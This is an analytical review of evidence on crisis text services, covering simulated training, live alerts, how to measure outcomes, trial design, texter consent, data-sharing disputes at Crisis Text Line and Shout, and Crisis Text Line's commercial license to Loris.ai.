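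Simulated texters can be unrealistic in other ways. Gong and colleagues had three language models write crisis conversations and compared them with the real ones about grief. The simulated texters moved directly from a negative message to a positive one 10% of the time, compared with 15% for real texters. When models played both texter and counselor, 64% of conversations ended with distress still high, compared with about a fifth of real ones, though the difference was partly due to the rule for ending the simulated conversations. The study didn't test CARE's simulated patients, which counseling experts had helped design, but a service could run the same comparison on any simulator before training people with it.

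No trial described here shows that simulated practice improves real conversations. In the CARE study, software simulated the patients and scored the trainees, and no group went without practice. The Dutch 113 trial is a reason for caution because Janssen and colleagues found no added benefit for visitors from workshops that taught counselors a new technique.

A large service could run the missing trial by giving simulated practice to a random half of its new volunteers. It would need about 7,700 conversations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in disengagement from 28% to 26%, plus somewhat more because conversations with the same counselor tend to be alike. For comparison, Crisis Text Line handles about 4,100 conversations a day.

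### Live alerts and the cost of false ones

Several of these tools could in principle run during a conversation and might show a supervisor which texters are likely to leave, which counselors have reached a pivotal moment, or whose mood keeps falling. Xu and colleagues propose alerting counselors on screen when a texter seems about to mention suicide. Their program maps 5,000 words by how often they occur together and how similar their meanings are. It then measures how close the texter's last ten messages are to messages in which other texters disclosed suicidal thoughts. Its AUC was 0.79 when half the test cases came just before a disclosure.

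Such events are much rarer in practice. The table assumes that each of two alerts is right 73% of the time, whether or not the event is coming. That is the forecaster's accuracy in *Hanging in the Balance*, and roughly what an AUC of 0.79 allows. The base rates come from the two Open Up studies.

| Per 1,000 conversations | Texter leaves without warning | Texter first mentions suicide or self-harm after ten or more messages |
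|---|---|---|
| Events | 286 | 40 |
| Correct alerts | 209 | 29 |
| Missed events | 77 | 11 |
| False alerts | 193 | 259 |
| Precision | 52% | 10% |

These figures allow only one alert per conversation. A program that checks after every message has many more chances to be wrong.

Alerts for pivotal moments would be even more frequent. Crisis Text Line's counselors send about 14 messages in an average conversation of 45 minutes. If the program flagged the top tenth of moments, as in the study, it would send about 1.4 alerts per conversation. A supervisor watching 100 conversations at once would get an alert roughly every 20 seconds, far too many to act on. One or two per conversation would be more manageable for a counselor.

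The harm a false alert does depends on how people respond to it. Little is lost if it prompts a counselor to ask about suicide, since many services want counselors to ask everyone anyway. But if it leads a supervisor to join the wrong conversation, another texter may go without help. An alert can also distract the counselor and delay the reply, which could cause the disengagement it was meant to prevent if slow replies drive texters away. Louie and colleagues cite research in which live suggestions distracted learners and made them dependent, so that some did worse once the help was gone.

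Letting counselors decide when to ask for help can limit interruptions. Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues (2021), in *Content-Based Recommender Support System for Counselors in a Suicide Prevention Chat Helpline*, designed a tool for counselors at 113 who can't think what to write. It searches past chats for similar situations and shows how colleagues responded. *Automated Behavioral Coding to Enhance the Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing* describes models trained on 253 chats from the same helpline to label what the counselor and visitor are doing, so that counselors can get feedback on their technique.

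Tripodi and colleagues suggest that live mood scores could show supervisors where help is needed, but for now they intend their model for research and training. They have not yet checked whether it works equally well for different groups of texters. Reviewing conversations afterwards is a safer way to start. A supervisor and a volunteer could reread the week's three worst downturns together, and a false alert would waste only a few minutes.

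## Measuring whether the conversation helped

Services and researchers have several ways to judge whether a conversation helped. A supervisor can reread a transcript to see how a counselor recovered from a mistake, but the transcript doesn't show how the texter felt the next morning. The easiest measures cover only the minutes around the conversation. Later suicide attempts and deaths matter most, but they are the hardest outcomes to study.

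| Measure | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Texter's survey | How the texter felt straight afterwards | Most texters don't answer |
| Judgment of the counselor or an independent rater | How the texter seemed, even if they skipped the survey | Counselors judge their own work, and raters have only the words |
| Change during the conversation | Whether distress fell between start and end | Distress often falls without help |
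| Later use of care | Whether the texter went on to see a doctor or therapist | Some would have gone anyway |
| Later attempts and deaths | Whether the service prevents suicide | Rare events, anonymous texters and no obvious comparison group |

### Texters' own answers

SAMHSA includes clients' perceptions of care among its National Outcome Measures (Gould, 2025, *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline*). *Crisis text-line interventions* (Gould, Pisani and colleagues, 2022) is the main study of these perceptions at a text service. It uses surveys from 85,877 people who texted Crisis Text Line between October 2017 and October 2018, or 22.5% of the 380,850 eligible texters.

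Of the texters who answered, 86.5% said the conversation was helpful. Texters also reported whether they now felt more, less or equally hopeful, depressed, overwhelmed and suicidal. The researchers reported changes in suicidal feelings only for texters whose counselor had recorded thoughts of suicide, who made up 23% of the sample.

Nearly a quarter of respondents skipped these later questions, and the published percentages count them as not having improved. The middle column below leaves them out. The last column gives results from an earlier study by Gould and other colleagues, which used 13,130 pairs of surveys taken before and after chats with the US Lifeline.

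| | Crisis Text Line, as published | Crisis Text Line, only those who answered the question | US Lifeline chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found it helpful | 86.5% | 86.5% | 66.8% |
| More hopeful | 37.8% | 49.4% | 31.5% |
| Less depressed | 27.6% | 36.1% | 26.8% |
| Less overwhelmed | 39.5% | 51.7% | 37.5% |
| Less suicidal (suicidal texters only) | 46.1% | 60.3% | 45% |

Finding a conversation helpful is clearly an easier test than feeling better after it. The paper's abstract says that nearly 90% of suicidal texters found the conversation helpful, but the figure for all texters was 86.5%, and suicidal texters gave slightly lower ratings. Among suicidal texters, 5.1% said they felt more suicidal afterwards (6.7% of those who answered that question).

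The Lifeline's lower helpfulness score is hard to explain. Gould and colleagues point out that almost 84% of its chat users had current or recent suicidal thoughts. But at Crisis Text Line, the odds of a "helpful" rating were only 9% to 26% lower for suicidal texters than for others, and would have to be about 90% lower to account for the whole gap between the services. Waiting times, the counselors or which users answered the survey may matter more.

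Some groups did worse than others. Among suicidal texters, 10.3% of those with more than ten conversations in the year felt more suicidal afterwards, compared with 3.9% of those with only one. Children aged 13 or younger were more likely than older teenagers and young adults to call the conversation helpful, but those who were suicidal were also more likely to feel more suicidal afterwards. Only four of the 26 suicidal texters aged 65 or over (15.4%) felt less suicidal, compared with 49.3% of those aged 14 to 24, but the oldest group was small.

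Helpfulness ratings were most strongly associated with the counselor's apparent concern. Of texters who strongly agreed that their counselor was genuinely concerned about them, 98.1% found the conversation helpful, compared with 14.5% of those who strongly disagreed. Texters answered both questions in the same survey, so those who felt relieved may simply have rated everything highly.

Imperial College London's evaluation of Shout adds accounts from former users and a count of safety plans. The count shows how often volunteers and texters made a plan, but not whether the texters later used it. People who liked the service may have been more willing to talk to researchers about it.

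### What the missing answers could hide

Suppose 20% of texters answer the survey and 85% of them say the conversation helped. The share helped among all texters is:

share helped = (response rate × share helped among responders) + (non-response rate × share helped among non-responders)

If 20% of texters answer a survey and 85% of those say the conversation helped, then 17% of all texters reported being helped (0.20 × 0.85). The conversation could have helped anywhere from none to all of the 80% who didn't answer, so the true share helped could be anywhere from 17% to 97%. If it helped 60% of the non-responders, the overall share would be 65%.

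The same calculation for Crisis Text Line gives a range from about 20% to 97%. Shout's response rate was 13.75%, so its range would span 86 percentage points whatever the responders said, and a larger sample at the same response rate would not narrow it.

Even these ranges leave some people out. Crisis Text Line does not send its survey after an emergency dispatch, and it gave the researchers no surveys from conversations with fewer than ten messages. The results therefore don't count it as a failure when a texter gives up after five messages or before a counselor arrives.

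Pisani, Gould and colleagues (2022), in *Individuals who text crisis text line*, compared texters who answered the survey with those who didn't on 237 features, including the counselor's risk rating, the time of day and the words texter and counselor used. The groups differed noticeably on 21. The researchers then gave more weight to respondents who resembled the non-respondents, which barely changed the estimates. Gould and colleagues describe this check only for the texters' characteristics, so it may not have covered the outcomes.

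Weighting corrects only for differences that the researchers can measure. In an invented example, half of all conversations are short, and 10% of texters answer the survey after a short conversation, compared with 30% after a long one. Among those who answer, 60% say a short conversation helped and 90% say a long one did. The raw result is 82.5% because long conversations supply most of the answers, and weighting by conversation length lowers it to 75%. But if short conversations helped only 30% of the texters who didn't answer, and long conversations helped non-responders as often as responders, the true figure is 61.5%, which no reweighting of the survey would reveal.

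Answers from some of the non-responders would be far more useful. A service could choose a random sample of them and try harder to reach them, perhaps with a single question the next day. Suppose 60% of the sample reply and 70% of those say the conversation helped. Ignoring sampling error, it then helped between 42% and 82% of all non-responders, depending on how many of the remaining 40% it helped. The overall range narrows from 17–97% to about 51–83%.

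Services could also offer a shorter survey or a small payment to a random half of texters. If this raised the response rate from 20% to 40% and lowered the share of responders who said the conversation helped from 85% to 75%, only 65% of the extra responders would have said it helped. The people who still didn't answer might also have been helped less often. Any message sent after the conversation carries a risk, because a parent or violent partner might read it. A counselor can ask permission to send one before saying goodbye, unless the texter has already left.

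### Judgments that cover the silent texters

Counselors and raters can assess conversations that have no survey response, but they tend to be less positive than users. In a 2026 review of suicide prevention services, Spahn and colleagues describe a study of the Quebec platform suicide.ca, where 82.6% of surveyed chat users said they felt better, but counselors reported a positive effect in only 56% of contacts. The surveyed users may have been more satisfied than the others, or the counselors may have missed improvements users felt but didn't mention.

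Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner (2020) review two studies with similarly modest results in *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*. In 526 chats from 2013 at the Dutch helpline 113, raters judged that 20.2% of visitors felt better and 33.1% did not. They could rate the change in suicidal ambivalence in only 189 of the chats. It improved in 18, worsened in 15 and stayed the same in the rest. In the other study, observers listened to 1,206 calls to suicide prevention centers in Quebec and used a seven-point scale to rate how close callers were to acting. The rating did not change in 76% of calls, fell in 16% and rose in 7.8%.

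These results are compatible with the surveys. A caller can feel much less alone but still have the same plan, and so get the same score on such a scale. Raters also can't see relief that a texter never puts into words.

Software can measure change in far more conversations. Mazzer, Curll and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in Mental State for Help-Seekers of Lifeline Australia's Online Chat Service*, analyzed 6,618 chats from April to June 2023. They worked with crisis workers and people who had been in crisis to draw up lists of words and phrases for distress and suicidality. They then split each chat into three parts with equal numbers of messages and compared how often the listed terms appeared in each. From the first part to the last, the frequency of distress terms fell by 0.79 standard deviations and that of suicidality terms by 0.49.

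The fall may overstate the relief. People describe their problem at the start and say goodbye at the end, so words like "hard" and "bad" would become rarer even if nobody felt better. These two measures also count words rather than their share of the text, so shorter messages near the end would lower both. Positive words became slightly rarer too. The method needs no survey, but the researchers kept only chats with at least ten messages from the person seeking help. These were about a third of the 20,569 chats that Lifeline Australia answered, and the missing ones are again mostly those that ended early.

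### What happens after the conversation

Most evidence about later outcomes comes from telephone lines. In one American study in Hoffberg and colleagues' review, researchers followed up with about half of 1,617 callers an average of 13 days later. Their distress had fallen during the call and fell further by the follow-up, but 11.7% had thought about suicide since the call. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much their distress would have fallen without the call.

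People can say what they think a crisis service prevented, but nobody can know what they would have done without it. In a study of Lifeline callers who had received follow-up calls, about 80% said the calls had stopped them from killing themselves. This shows how much they valued the calls, but not how many suicides the calls prevented.

Medical records can show whether people got care even if they don't answer a follow-up survey. Researchers matched calls to the American Veterans Crisis Line with veterans' health service records for 13,444 callers whom the line had referred for care. Of these callers, 91% had used the health service before. Within seven days, 91% of these existing patients and 71% of the other callers had come in for care. This is strong evidence that callers got care, but some would have had appointments without the referral.

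Death records can be misleading without a fair comparison. A Hong Kong study matched users of a telephone helpline for older people with coroners' records from 2012 to 2015. The users' suicide rate was 2.6 times that of older people in general. The helpline served people who were already at higher risk, so this doesn't show that it did harm. A fair comparison would be with equally troubled people who never used the helpline, but they are hard to find.

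Text services have little follow-up evidence on whether their conversations helped. The krisenchat study *Suicidal Ideation Among Children and Young Adults* found high satisfaction among suicidal users but had no follow-up data, so it couldn't show whether they had reached a therapist or their suicidal thoughts had eased.

### What young adults valued, disliked and feared

Interviews can reveal details that a yes-or-no question about helpfulness misses. LaForge and colleagues interviewed 39 people aged 18 to 25 in Oregon in 2024. All had experienced suicidal thoughts, and 26 had used a text service.

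Many texters valued having someone to write to when they didn't want to burden a friend or wake a therapist. Some texted from a bus or a lecture, and one lived in an abusive home where a spoken call could have been dangerous. Another used text lines to build the confidence to tell her therapist that she was suicidal. A survey at the end of the conversation would miss that benefit.

Besides finding replies robotic, several participants complained that they received lists of resources before they felt understood. One said that breathing exercises didn't work for him and asked to skip them, but the counselor sent them anyway. Others feared that an honest answer would bring the police, a forced hospital stay or a call to their parents, or leave a record that a future employer might find. Some had heard such stories on social media. A few hinted that they chose how much to disclose to get support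 without triggering an emergency response, so counselors' risk ratings may be too low.

Participants in LaForge and colleagues' study described text services as "hit or miss". One participant, whom the paper calls Wyn, got little help from the replies but found it steadying to admit needing help and ask for it. Wyn also kept texting, so a service can't assume that people who return were satisfied. The paper says that no participant reported worse distress because of a text service, but it also quotes one who said it had made them feel "slightly worse" as a teenager.

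The sample was small and unrepresentative. Of the 39 participants, 33 belonged to a sexual minority and 31 were white. The interviewer told them she was a volunteer crisis text counselor, which may have softened some criticism. The interviews can't show how common any of these experiences is, but they suggest questions that surveys should include, such as whether the counselor responded to what the texter had actually written.

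### Why randomized trials are rare and what could replace them

The two reviews differ in tone. Hoffberg and colleagues found 33 studies published between 1990 and May 2018. Three measured the outcomes of chats, and none measured the outcomes of text messages. The reviewers rated 80% of the studies at high risk of bias and only one, the Hong Kong study, at low risk, and concluded that high-quality evidence was lacking.

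Spahn and colleagues searched for studies of adults up to September 2025 and found seven on text-based services, from Canada, the United States and the Netherlands. Six were about conversations with counselors, and all six reported benefits. The seventh was about a moderated forum where suicidal people wrote to each other. Its results were less encouraging, as 35% of users felt better and 12% felt worse.

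The review calls the evidence for crisis lines robust, but it did not rate the quality of the studies, and most of them measured outcomes only immediately after the contact. It also doesn't include the Crisis Text Line survey. The newer studies strengthen the evidence that many people feel better by the end of a conversation, but they add little evidence that the conversation was the cause.

A trial in the same review shows why a comparison group matters. Researchers screened 421 men for depression and suicide risk and told them about sources of support, then sent a randomly chosen half to a special website as well. Suicidal thoughts fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them, so a study of the website group alone would have made the website look effective.

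A crisis service can't ethically create a control group by turning away a random half of the people who text it. Asking for informed consent first would delay help, and most services promise anonymity, which makes it hard to follow up with people later. When Janssen and colleagues compared two counseling styles at 113, the Dutch suicide prevention service, only a very small share of visitors completed questionnaires, even immediately after the chat.

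Sample size is another obstacle. If 50 in 100,000 texters died by suicide within a year and a better service cut this to 40, a trial would need about 700,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a fall in suicide attempts from 5% to 4% would take only about 6,700 in each group, but the researchers would have to reach nearly all of them again. In the Quebec study of calls, the follow-up a week later covered 8.7% of the original sample.

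Services can still randomize how they help. In a staggered roll-out, every center eventually gets the new training, but in random order, and centers still waiting serve as the comparison group. Gould and colleagues used this design in their Lifeline trial of a suicide intervention course, in which observers listened to 1,507 calls. The odds that a caller seemed less suicidal by the end of the call were 74% higher when the counselor had taken the course. A text service could use the same design to test a new safety-planning method, or offer a follow-up message to a random half of the texters who agree to one.

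Small additions are even easier to test. The Dutch helpline 113 randomly gave 772 visitors to the self-test on its website either a standard message or one that addressed their reasons for not seeking help. The tailored message made no difference. Of those who received it, 33.1% followed the link to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of those who received the standard message.

Wait times in a busy queue depend partly on chance. Of two similar texters who write on the same kind of evening, one may wait a minute and the other twenty because of who else happened to be texting. Comparing the later outcomes of such texters could show how much a prompt reply helps without anyone deliberately delaying help, provided that researchers also count the people who gave up waiting.

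To measure suicide attempts and deaths, these designs would need to link conversations to hospital and death records. Linking them requires a name or phone number, which services remove before they share transcripts. The use of Shout's conversations in research has already caused a dispute, even without that link.

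## Obtaining consent and sharing conversations with researchers

People text a crisis service to get help, not to take part in a study. Studying their conversations could still help future texters, and academics asked Crisis Text Line for access from early on. In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*, founding board member danah boyd (2022) recalls that the service had questions about how best to support texters but too few staff to analyze the data itself.

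### The Crisis Text Line pilot

Crisis Text Line's first approach to sharing conversations with researchers was an 18-month pilot in 2016 and 2017, which Pisani, Kanuri and colleagues (2019) describe in *Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships*. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, an American health charity, funded the pilot, which cost about $900,000. The service recruited a data ethics committee of 15 people from 13 institutions, with expertise in areas such as data security, research ethics and psychology. Crisis Text Line's chief data scientist, Bob Filbin, chaired the committee, and the service's executives had the final say on policy.

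Each research team went through the same steps:

1. The team applied in one of five quarterly rounds. Staff checked its competence, the value of the project and the risks to texters' privacy.
2. The ethics committee scored the applications that passed.
3. The team obtained approval from its university's institutional review board (IRB), the committee that reviews research on people for ethics. The lead researcher and the university both signed a data use agreement.
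4. The service removed identifying details and built a dataset containing only what the project needed, for use for up to a year.
5. The team worked on a remote computer that the service controlled, with copying, pasting and exporting switched off.
6. Staff checked results before releasing them, and read manuscripts before the team sent them to a journal.

More than 100 teams applied and the service accepted 20, from 18 universities. One project looked for signs that young people who had suffered abuse were seeking help, and another compared the weather with the number of conversations. The first teams waited about nine months for their data, and none had published results when the 2019 paper was written. They had no funding, so many did the work at weekends.

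The service found the program too expensive to keep. Hosting one team's data cost about $500 a month, and staff spent more time on support than expected. The service switched to a few long-term partners and to visiting researchers who worked at its offices for three to six months.

This was cheaper and more secure, but fewer outsiders could ask questions. It also gave the service more control over how findings reach the public, which Pisani and colleagues consider an advantage. That control is also a reason to read the research with caution, because a partner who depends on the service for data has less reason to study its failures.

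### What removing names does and does not prevent

Before sharing transcripts, Crisis Text Line removes details such as names, addresses, email addresses and social media handles, and makes others, such as the name of a university, less specific. Shout (2022) also lists city names, postcodes, workplaces, web links and phone numbers among the details it removes. Researchers then can't look up or call a texter, and a leaked file would do less harm.

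The texter's story remains, though, and a few ordinary facts in it can identify the texter. Each row of the table adds one fact to those above it and shows how many people would match them all. The share of people who match each fact is invented, and the table assumes that the facts are unrelated.

| Fact in the transcript | Share of people it fits | Matches in a city of 500,000 | Matches in a country of 67 million |
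|---|---|---|---|
| Girl aged 17 | 0.6% | 3,000 | 402,000 |
| Has a twin | 3% | 90 | 12,060 |
| Father died in the past year | 0.3% | 0.27 | 36 |
| Gave up a sport after an operation | 0.2% | 0.0005 | 0.07 |

If the transcript names the city, the first three facts probably fit only one girl. Removing the city protects her by raising that number to about 36, but the fourth fact singles her out again. A classmate could recognize her without this arithmetic. A stranger could compare the transcript with social media posts to identify her. *Advancing a Consent-Forward Paradigm for Digital Mental Health Data* (Pendse, Stapleton and colleagues, 2024) raises this risk.

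Software also misses some identifiers. If 1 in 100 messages contained one and the software found 99% of them, about 1,080 messages in a dataset of 10.8 million would still contain a name, address or similar detail.

Volunteers face a different risk because their writing style might identify them even after names are removed. Some write thousands of messages, and the 2019 study of counselors' language found that most counselors' writing grows more distinctive with experience. Someone with other samples of a volunteer's writing might be able to match those samples to the shared conversations.

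Pisani and colleagues warn that it takes very few pieces of information to identify a person, and that identification gets easier as a dataset grows larger and more personal. They don't report trying to measure how many texters someone could identify from the pilot's transcripts. A service could measure this by paying a team to try to identify texters from a sample of transcripts, under the same security rules as other researchers.

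According to boyd, Crisis Text Line knew that scrubbing names from its transcripts might fail, so it also limited researchers' access and banned re-identification by contract. These rules make misuse less likely, but they don't make the transcripts anonymous.

Pendse and colleagues cite a complaint in which the US Federal Trade Commission warned that people could lose jobs, housing or insurance if their mental health data were exposed. They also describe a former British health service program that used records of people's past contact with crisis services to deny them further hospital care. That program didn't involve re-identified transcripts, but it shows why someone might not want others to know they had texted a crisis line.

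Removing details also limits research. It prevents researchers from linking conversations to hospital and death records, and it can delete a warning sign, such as the name of a particular bridge.

### The dispute over consent

Tim Reierson, who volunteered for Crisis Text Line from April 2020 to August 2021, wrote an open letter in November 2021 objecting to the 2019 paper. The *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, which had published the paper, invited him to write a shorter commentary, and it appeared in December 2024. In *Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships”*, Reierson (2024) describes himself as a research subject because the transcripts contain volunteers' words as well as texters'.

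The pilot required the service to tell texters about research "in an unobtrusive way", which it did by sending a link to its terms before every conversation. By 2022, when the arrangement became a public controversy, the link led to a 50-paragraph disclosure, according to *The Crisis Text Line Responds to Scrutiny Over Sharing Data With For-Profit* in the student newspaper The Waltonian. Reierson argues that a person in crisis can't give meaningful consent this way. The service also used these terms to claim broad control over the data for any purpose.

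He adds that research on children has stricter rules, which the 2019 paper does not meaningfully address. This is a substantial gap for a service with so many young texters. A 14-year-old who texts about violence at home can hardly ask a parent to sign a consent form, so a service would need another protection, such as an independent adult who reviews each project on behalf of minors.

In July 2022, Reierson also asked the service's lawyers whether it believed volunteers had consented to research, and got no reply. That October, the service posted separate terms for volunteers, which applied only from then on. He takes this as a sign that earlier volunteers had not given informed consent.

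Crisis Text Line's chief executive, Trujillo, disagrees. All volunteers accepted the general privacy policy, which mentioned sharing anonymized data with researchers, and Trujillo says that this consent still holds. Trujillo also dates the separate volunteer policy to 2021, not 2022. The argument from consent is stronger for volunteers than for texters, because volunteers can read a policy at a calm moment. But they had to accept the policy to volunteer, and agreeing to a general policy is not the same as agreeing to a study of how well they counsel.

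In *Authors' Reply* (Pisani, Gallo and colleagues, 2025), most of the original authors concede that the terms "could have been simplified" but stand by the paper because every project first needed IRB review. An IRB considers whether the consent process is adequate and whether vulnerable people, including minors, have enough protection.

Pisani and colleagues complicate this defense in the same reply when they note that IRBs often decide that a study of existing data without identifying details doesn't count as research on human subjects under US rules. An IRB that decides this doesn't need to ask whether texters consented. Texters' protection then depends on how well the service removed identifying details, which the pilot did not measure. Pisani and colleagues don't say how many of the 20 projects had a full review.

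Another problem, according to Reierson, is that the IRBs may have relied on the service's promise never to allow commercial use of its data. The service abandoned that promise when it licensed data to Loris.ai, a company it had helped create.

Trujillo defends the service's current arrangements as well as its past ones. The privacy policy now opens with a plain summary that mentions research, and an IRB has overseen the service's in-house studies since 2023. But texters must still accept the policy to get help, so they can't refuse research at the start, though they can ask the service to delete their data afterwards.

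Boyd, who oversaw research for the board, writes that texters "were not consenting to be studied" and says of the terms of service, "I knew darn straight that no one would read it." Even so, boyd thought it would be wrong not to use the conversations to train counselors, even without explicit consent, because the service exists to help people in crisis. Outside research was a harder decision because boyd had generally opposed studies of people's private data from companies, but boyd made an exception for projects that could help texters.

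That argument is stronger for some projects than for others. A study that shows counselors how to respond to abused children may directly help the next child who texts. A study that compares conversations with weather data has a less obvious benefit, yet the texter's privacy is at stake in both.

In an editorial on the exchange, the journal's editor, Eysenbach, agreed that a link to terms is not necessarily informed consent and that people in crisis can't be expected to read them. But he rejected the charge that the paper had made such links a standard for consent, since it also required IRB approval, and he concluded that its guidelines were still valid. He also pointed out that the rules on consent can be more flexible in emergency care. That comparison is limited because research, unlike emergency treatment, can usually wait.

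Eysenbach also lists conditions that a 2024 paper proposed for research on vulnerable people without their explicit permission. Researchers should produce socially valuable knowledge, share the benefits and burdens fairly, be open about how they use the data, let people withdraw their data, give those affected a say in the design, and report results responsibly. The pilot met some of these conditions, but Pisani and colleagues do not describe any role for texters in choosing or designing the projects.

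The journal also changed the authors' statement of interests. In their reply, the authors had argued that unpaid advisory roles at a nonprofit were not a conflict of interest. The editors disagreed because the journal's policy had listed advisory board membership since 2017. The JMIR Editorial Office's *Correction* (2024) states that two authors sat on the service's clinical advisory board, seven sat on the data ethics committee and one had managed the pilot as a paid employee. Two other authors were senior staff who knew about the Loris.ai license when they submitted the paper, but no author reported a financial stake in the company.

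The editors saw no attempt to deceive and did not retract the paper. The fuller statement still affects how much weight the paper deserves, because its conclusion that the pilot met its ethical aims came from people who had designed, run or advised the pilot.

### Shout's promise

Shout got into trouble over a much more specific promise. In March 2020 it told texters on its website that "individual conversations cannot and will not ever be shared", according to The New Daily's *Royals' mental health helpline exposed user conversations*, which draws on reporting by The Guardian. Shout had removed the sentence by late 2021. In December 2021, Imperial College London published Liu and colleagues' study of 10.8 million messages from 271,445 Shout conversations between February 2018 and April 2020, some of them with texters as young as 13.

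The dataset probably included most of the people who had used Shout by then. Shout had about 193,000 conversations up to the end of 2019 and 356,000 in 2020, according to Mental Health Innovations' *Trustees' Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2022). If a third of the 2020 conversations took place by the end of April, the study covered about 87% of all Shout conversations up to that point.

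The word "exposed" in the headline overstates what happened. Shout removed names, phone numbers and addresses, Imperial gave the study ethical approval, and trained researchers could read the conversations only on a secure server. The promise was still misleading, because someone who read it would not have expected that a researcher could read their conversation, even with their name removed.

Shout said in February 2022 that it shares only anonymized data with selected academic partners, and that "researchers cannot access complete conversations". The New Daily reports that the Imperial project received "full conversations". Both statements could be true if Shout considers a conversation incomplete once it has removed the identifying details, but few texters would understand "complete conversations" that way.

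The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, investigated the case. Mental Health Innovations, the charity under investigation, reports that the inquiry ended in March 2023 and found the press allegations "entirely unfounded". Even if this account is accurate, a finding under data protection law wouldn't settle whether Shout had kept its promises to texters. The charity also says that the press coverage made fundraising much harder and led to substantial legal fees.

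Shout has stopped relying on consent as its legal basis for holding texters' conversations. Since November 6, 2023, it has relied mainly on its "legitimate interests" in running and improving the service, and on the "substantial public interest" in confidential support, according to its privacy notice (Shout, 2026). This is more candid than treating a link as consent, but it means Shout no longer claims to have texters' agreement.

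Texters can object to how Shout uses their personal information, or have it deleted. Otherwise, Shout keeps identifiable records for up to seven years. It keeps anonymized data indefinitely and doesn't promise to delete it on request. Shout has used anonymized data to build an AI texter for volunteers to practice with. It is still working with Imperial on several projects that apply machine learning to the conversations, according to Mental Health Innovations' *Academic partnerships*.

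### Other ways to ask, and what they cost

Pendse and colleagues propose that consent should be voluntary, informed, reversible, specific and not burdensome. Requiring texters to accept linked terms before they get help meets most of these criteria poorly, although texters can partly reverse their consent by sending a deletion keyword. The alternatives give texters more say or better protection, but each has a drawback.

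| Design | Conversations available for research | Main bias or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in before the conversation | Unknown | People in the most urgent danger may ignore the question or say yes just to get help |
| Request after the crisis | Perhaps 11% to 18% | Leaves out people who quit early or don't reply |
| Preferences set in advance | Probably few | Leaves out people new to mental health services |
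| Deletion on request | Probably nearly all | Only people who know about the option can use it |
| Closed analysis environment | All | The service chooses who gets access, and texters have no say |
| Panel of former texters | All | A few people speak for everyone |

The estimate for asking for consent after the crisis assumes that texters answer as often as they answer the services' closing surveys (22.5% for Crisis Text Line and 13.75% for Shout), and that 80% of those who answer agree. At Crisis Text Line's rate, the 1.7 million conversations it had held by January 2018 would have yielded about 306,000 with consent, enough for many studies.

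Differences in who consents are a bigger problem than the smaller number of conversations. Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 conversations are high-risk, and that 10% of high-risk texters consent compared with 20% of the others. Researchers would have 200 high-risk conversations and 19,600 others. They would lose 90% of the examples most useful for a risk classifier, and high-risk conversations would appear to make up about 1% of the total instead of 2%. The problem would be even worse for research on disengagement, because texters who leave a conversation are the least likely to answer a consent request.

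Asking at the start would reach those people, but a person in danger would have to deal with another question before reaching a counselor. An opt-out would keep more of the data because few people would bother to use it, but for the same reason, not opting out would be weak evidence that someone agrees. Pendse and colleagues warn that repeated requests could discourage people from seeking help. They also expect that some underrepresented groups may withhold their data because they distrust researchers, so the findings could fit those groups less well.

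Pendse and colleagues suggest that people could record their wishes, while they are well, in a digital document on their phone. Services would read the document when the person made contact and would collect no data from anyone without one. A text service has to store messages to function, so in practice the ban on collecting data could cover only research. Even then, it would exclude most people contacting a service for the first time, a group that made up about 29% of Shout's users in 2022.

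Researchers lose little data to deletion requests, partly because texters may not know they can make them. According to boyd, Crisis Text Line trained counselors to explain its deletion keyword if a texter asked. But someone who doesn't realize the service keeps conversations has no reason to ask. Counselors could mention the keyword when they say goodbye. Deleting a conversation also can't change a study that has already been published.

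A closed environment like the pilot's keeps every conversation and makes copying harder. It protects texters from careless researchers without giving them a choice. Services can add protection to the results with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no published figure depends much on any one person. Formally, for any possible result,

P(result with your conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

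A smaller ε means stronger privacy and more noise. With ε = 0.1, including your conversation can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. If each person adds at most one to a count, the standard method changes the count by about 10 on average. That hardly matters for a count of 2,000, but it makes a count of 12 nearly useless, so the lost accuracy mostly affects research into small groups such as older texters. The method also doesn't stop a researcher inside the environment from reading a transcript and recognizing someone.

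A panel of former texters could reject projects that most texters would find intrusive and help write a consent request that people understand. Pendse and colleagues cite a study in which young people in India, South Africa and the UK were enthusiastic about contributing mental health data as long as they could help decide how researchers used it. But a panel can't consent for other texters, and people who had a bad experience may be less willing to join.

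A service could combine a panel with a request for consent after the crisis, then compare the people who agreed with everyone else to see how biased the data had become. The comparison would need only counts, such as the number of high-risk conversations in each group, which the service could produce without showing anyone the transcripts. But those counts would still use information from people who had refused or never answered, so the service would have to explain this in the request.

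## Commercial use of crisis conversations

A texter who wouldn't mind a university studying their conversation may still object to a company profiting from it. In 2016 Crisis Text Line promised never to allow commercial use of its data. Less than two years later, it licensed conversations to Loris.ai, a for-profit company it had helped create.

### From "Never ever ever" to a license

The promise appeared on a page for researchers applying for data. The service answered the question "Are you selling this?" with "Nope. Heck no. Not gonna happen. Yuck. Gross." It then specified "no commercial use. Never ever ever." Reierson, the former volunteer who also objected to the service's consent process, dates the page to between February 2016 and July 2017.

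By July 29, 2017, the page redirected to a general statement of the service's data philosophy, which did not ban commercial use. The redirect doesn't prove that anyone was already planning a company. Five days later, the service told its data ethics committee that the research program would close at the end of September, so it no longer needed a page for applicants. But it still held the conversations, and it did not move the promise to the new page.

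Loris.ai was founded on November 16, 2017, and obtained its license to use de-identified conversations on January 10, 2018, according to public records cited by Reierson. Nancy Lublin, the founder of Crisis Text Line, was chief executive of both organizations for at least a year and a half, according to Silicon Republic's summary of a Politico investigation. Loris pledged to share some of its revenue with the charity. boyd, who voted for the arrangement as a board member, says Crisis Text Line kept a significant share in the company and the right to a seat on Loris's board.

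Boyd describes the original plan as a training business. Volunteers had told the board that their crisis training also helped them at work, and Lublin proposed selling training to companies. The board rejected any plan that gave Loris full access to the service's systems. Instead, the board gave Loris the same terms as researchers, which allowed controlled access to scrubbed data, and limited use of the data to building models for training.

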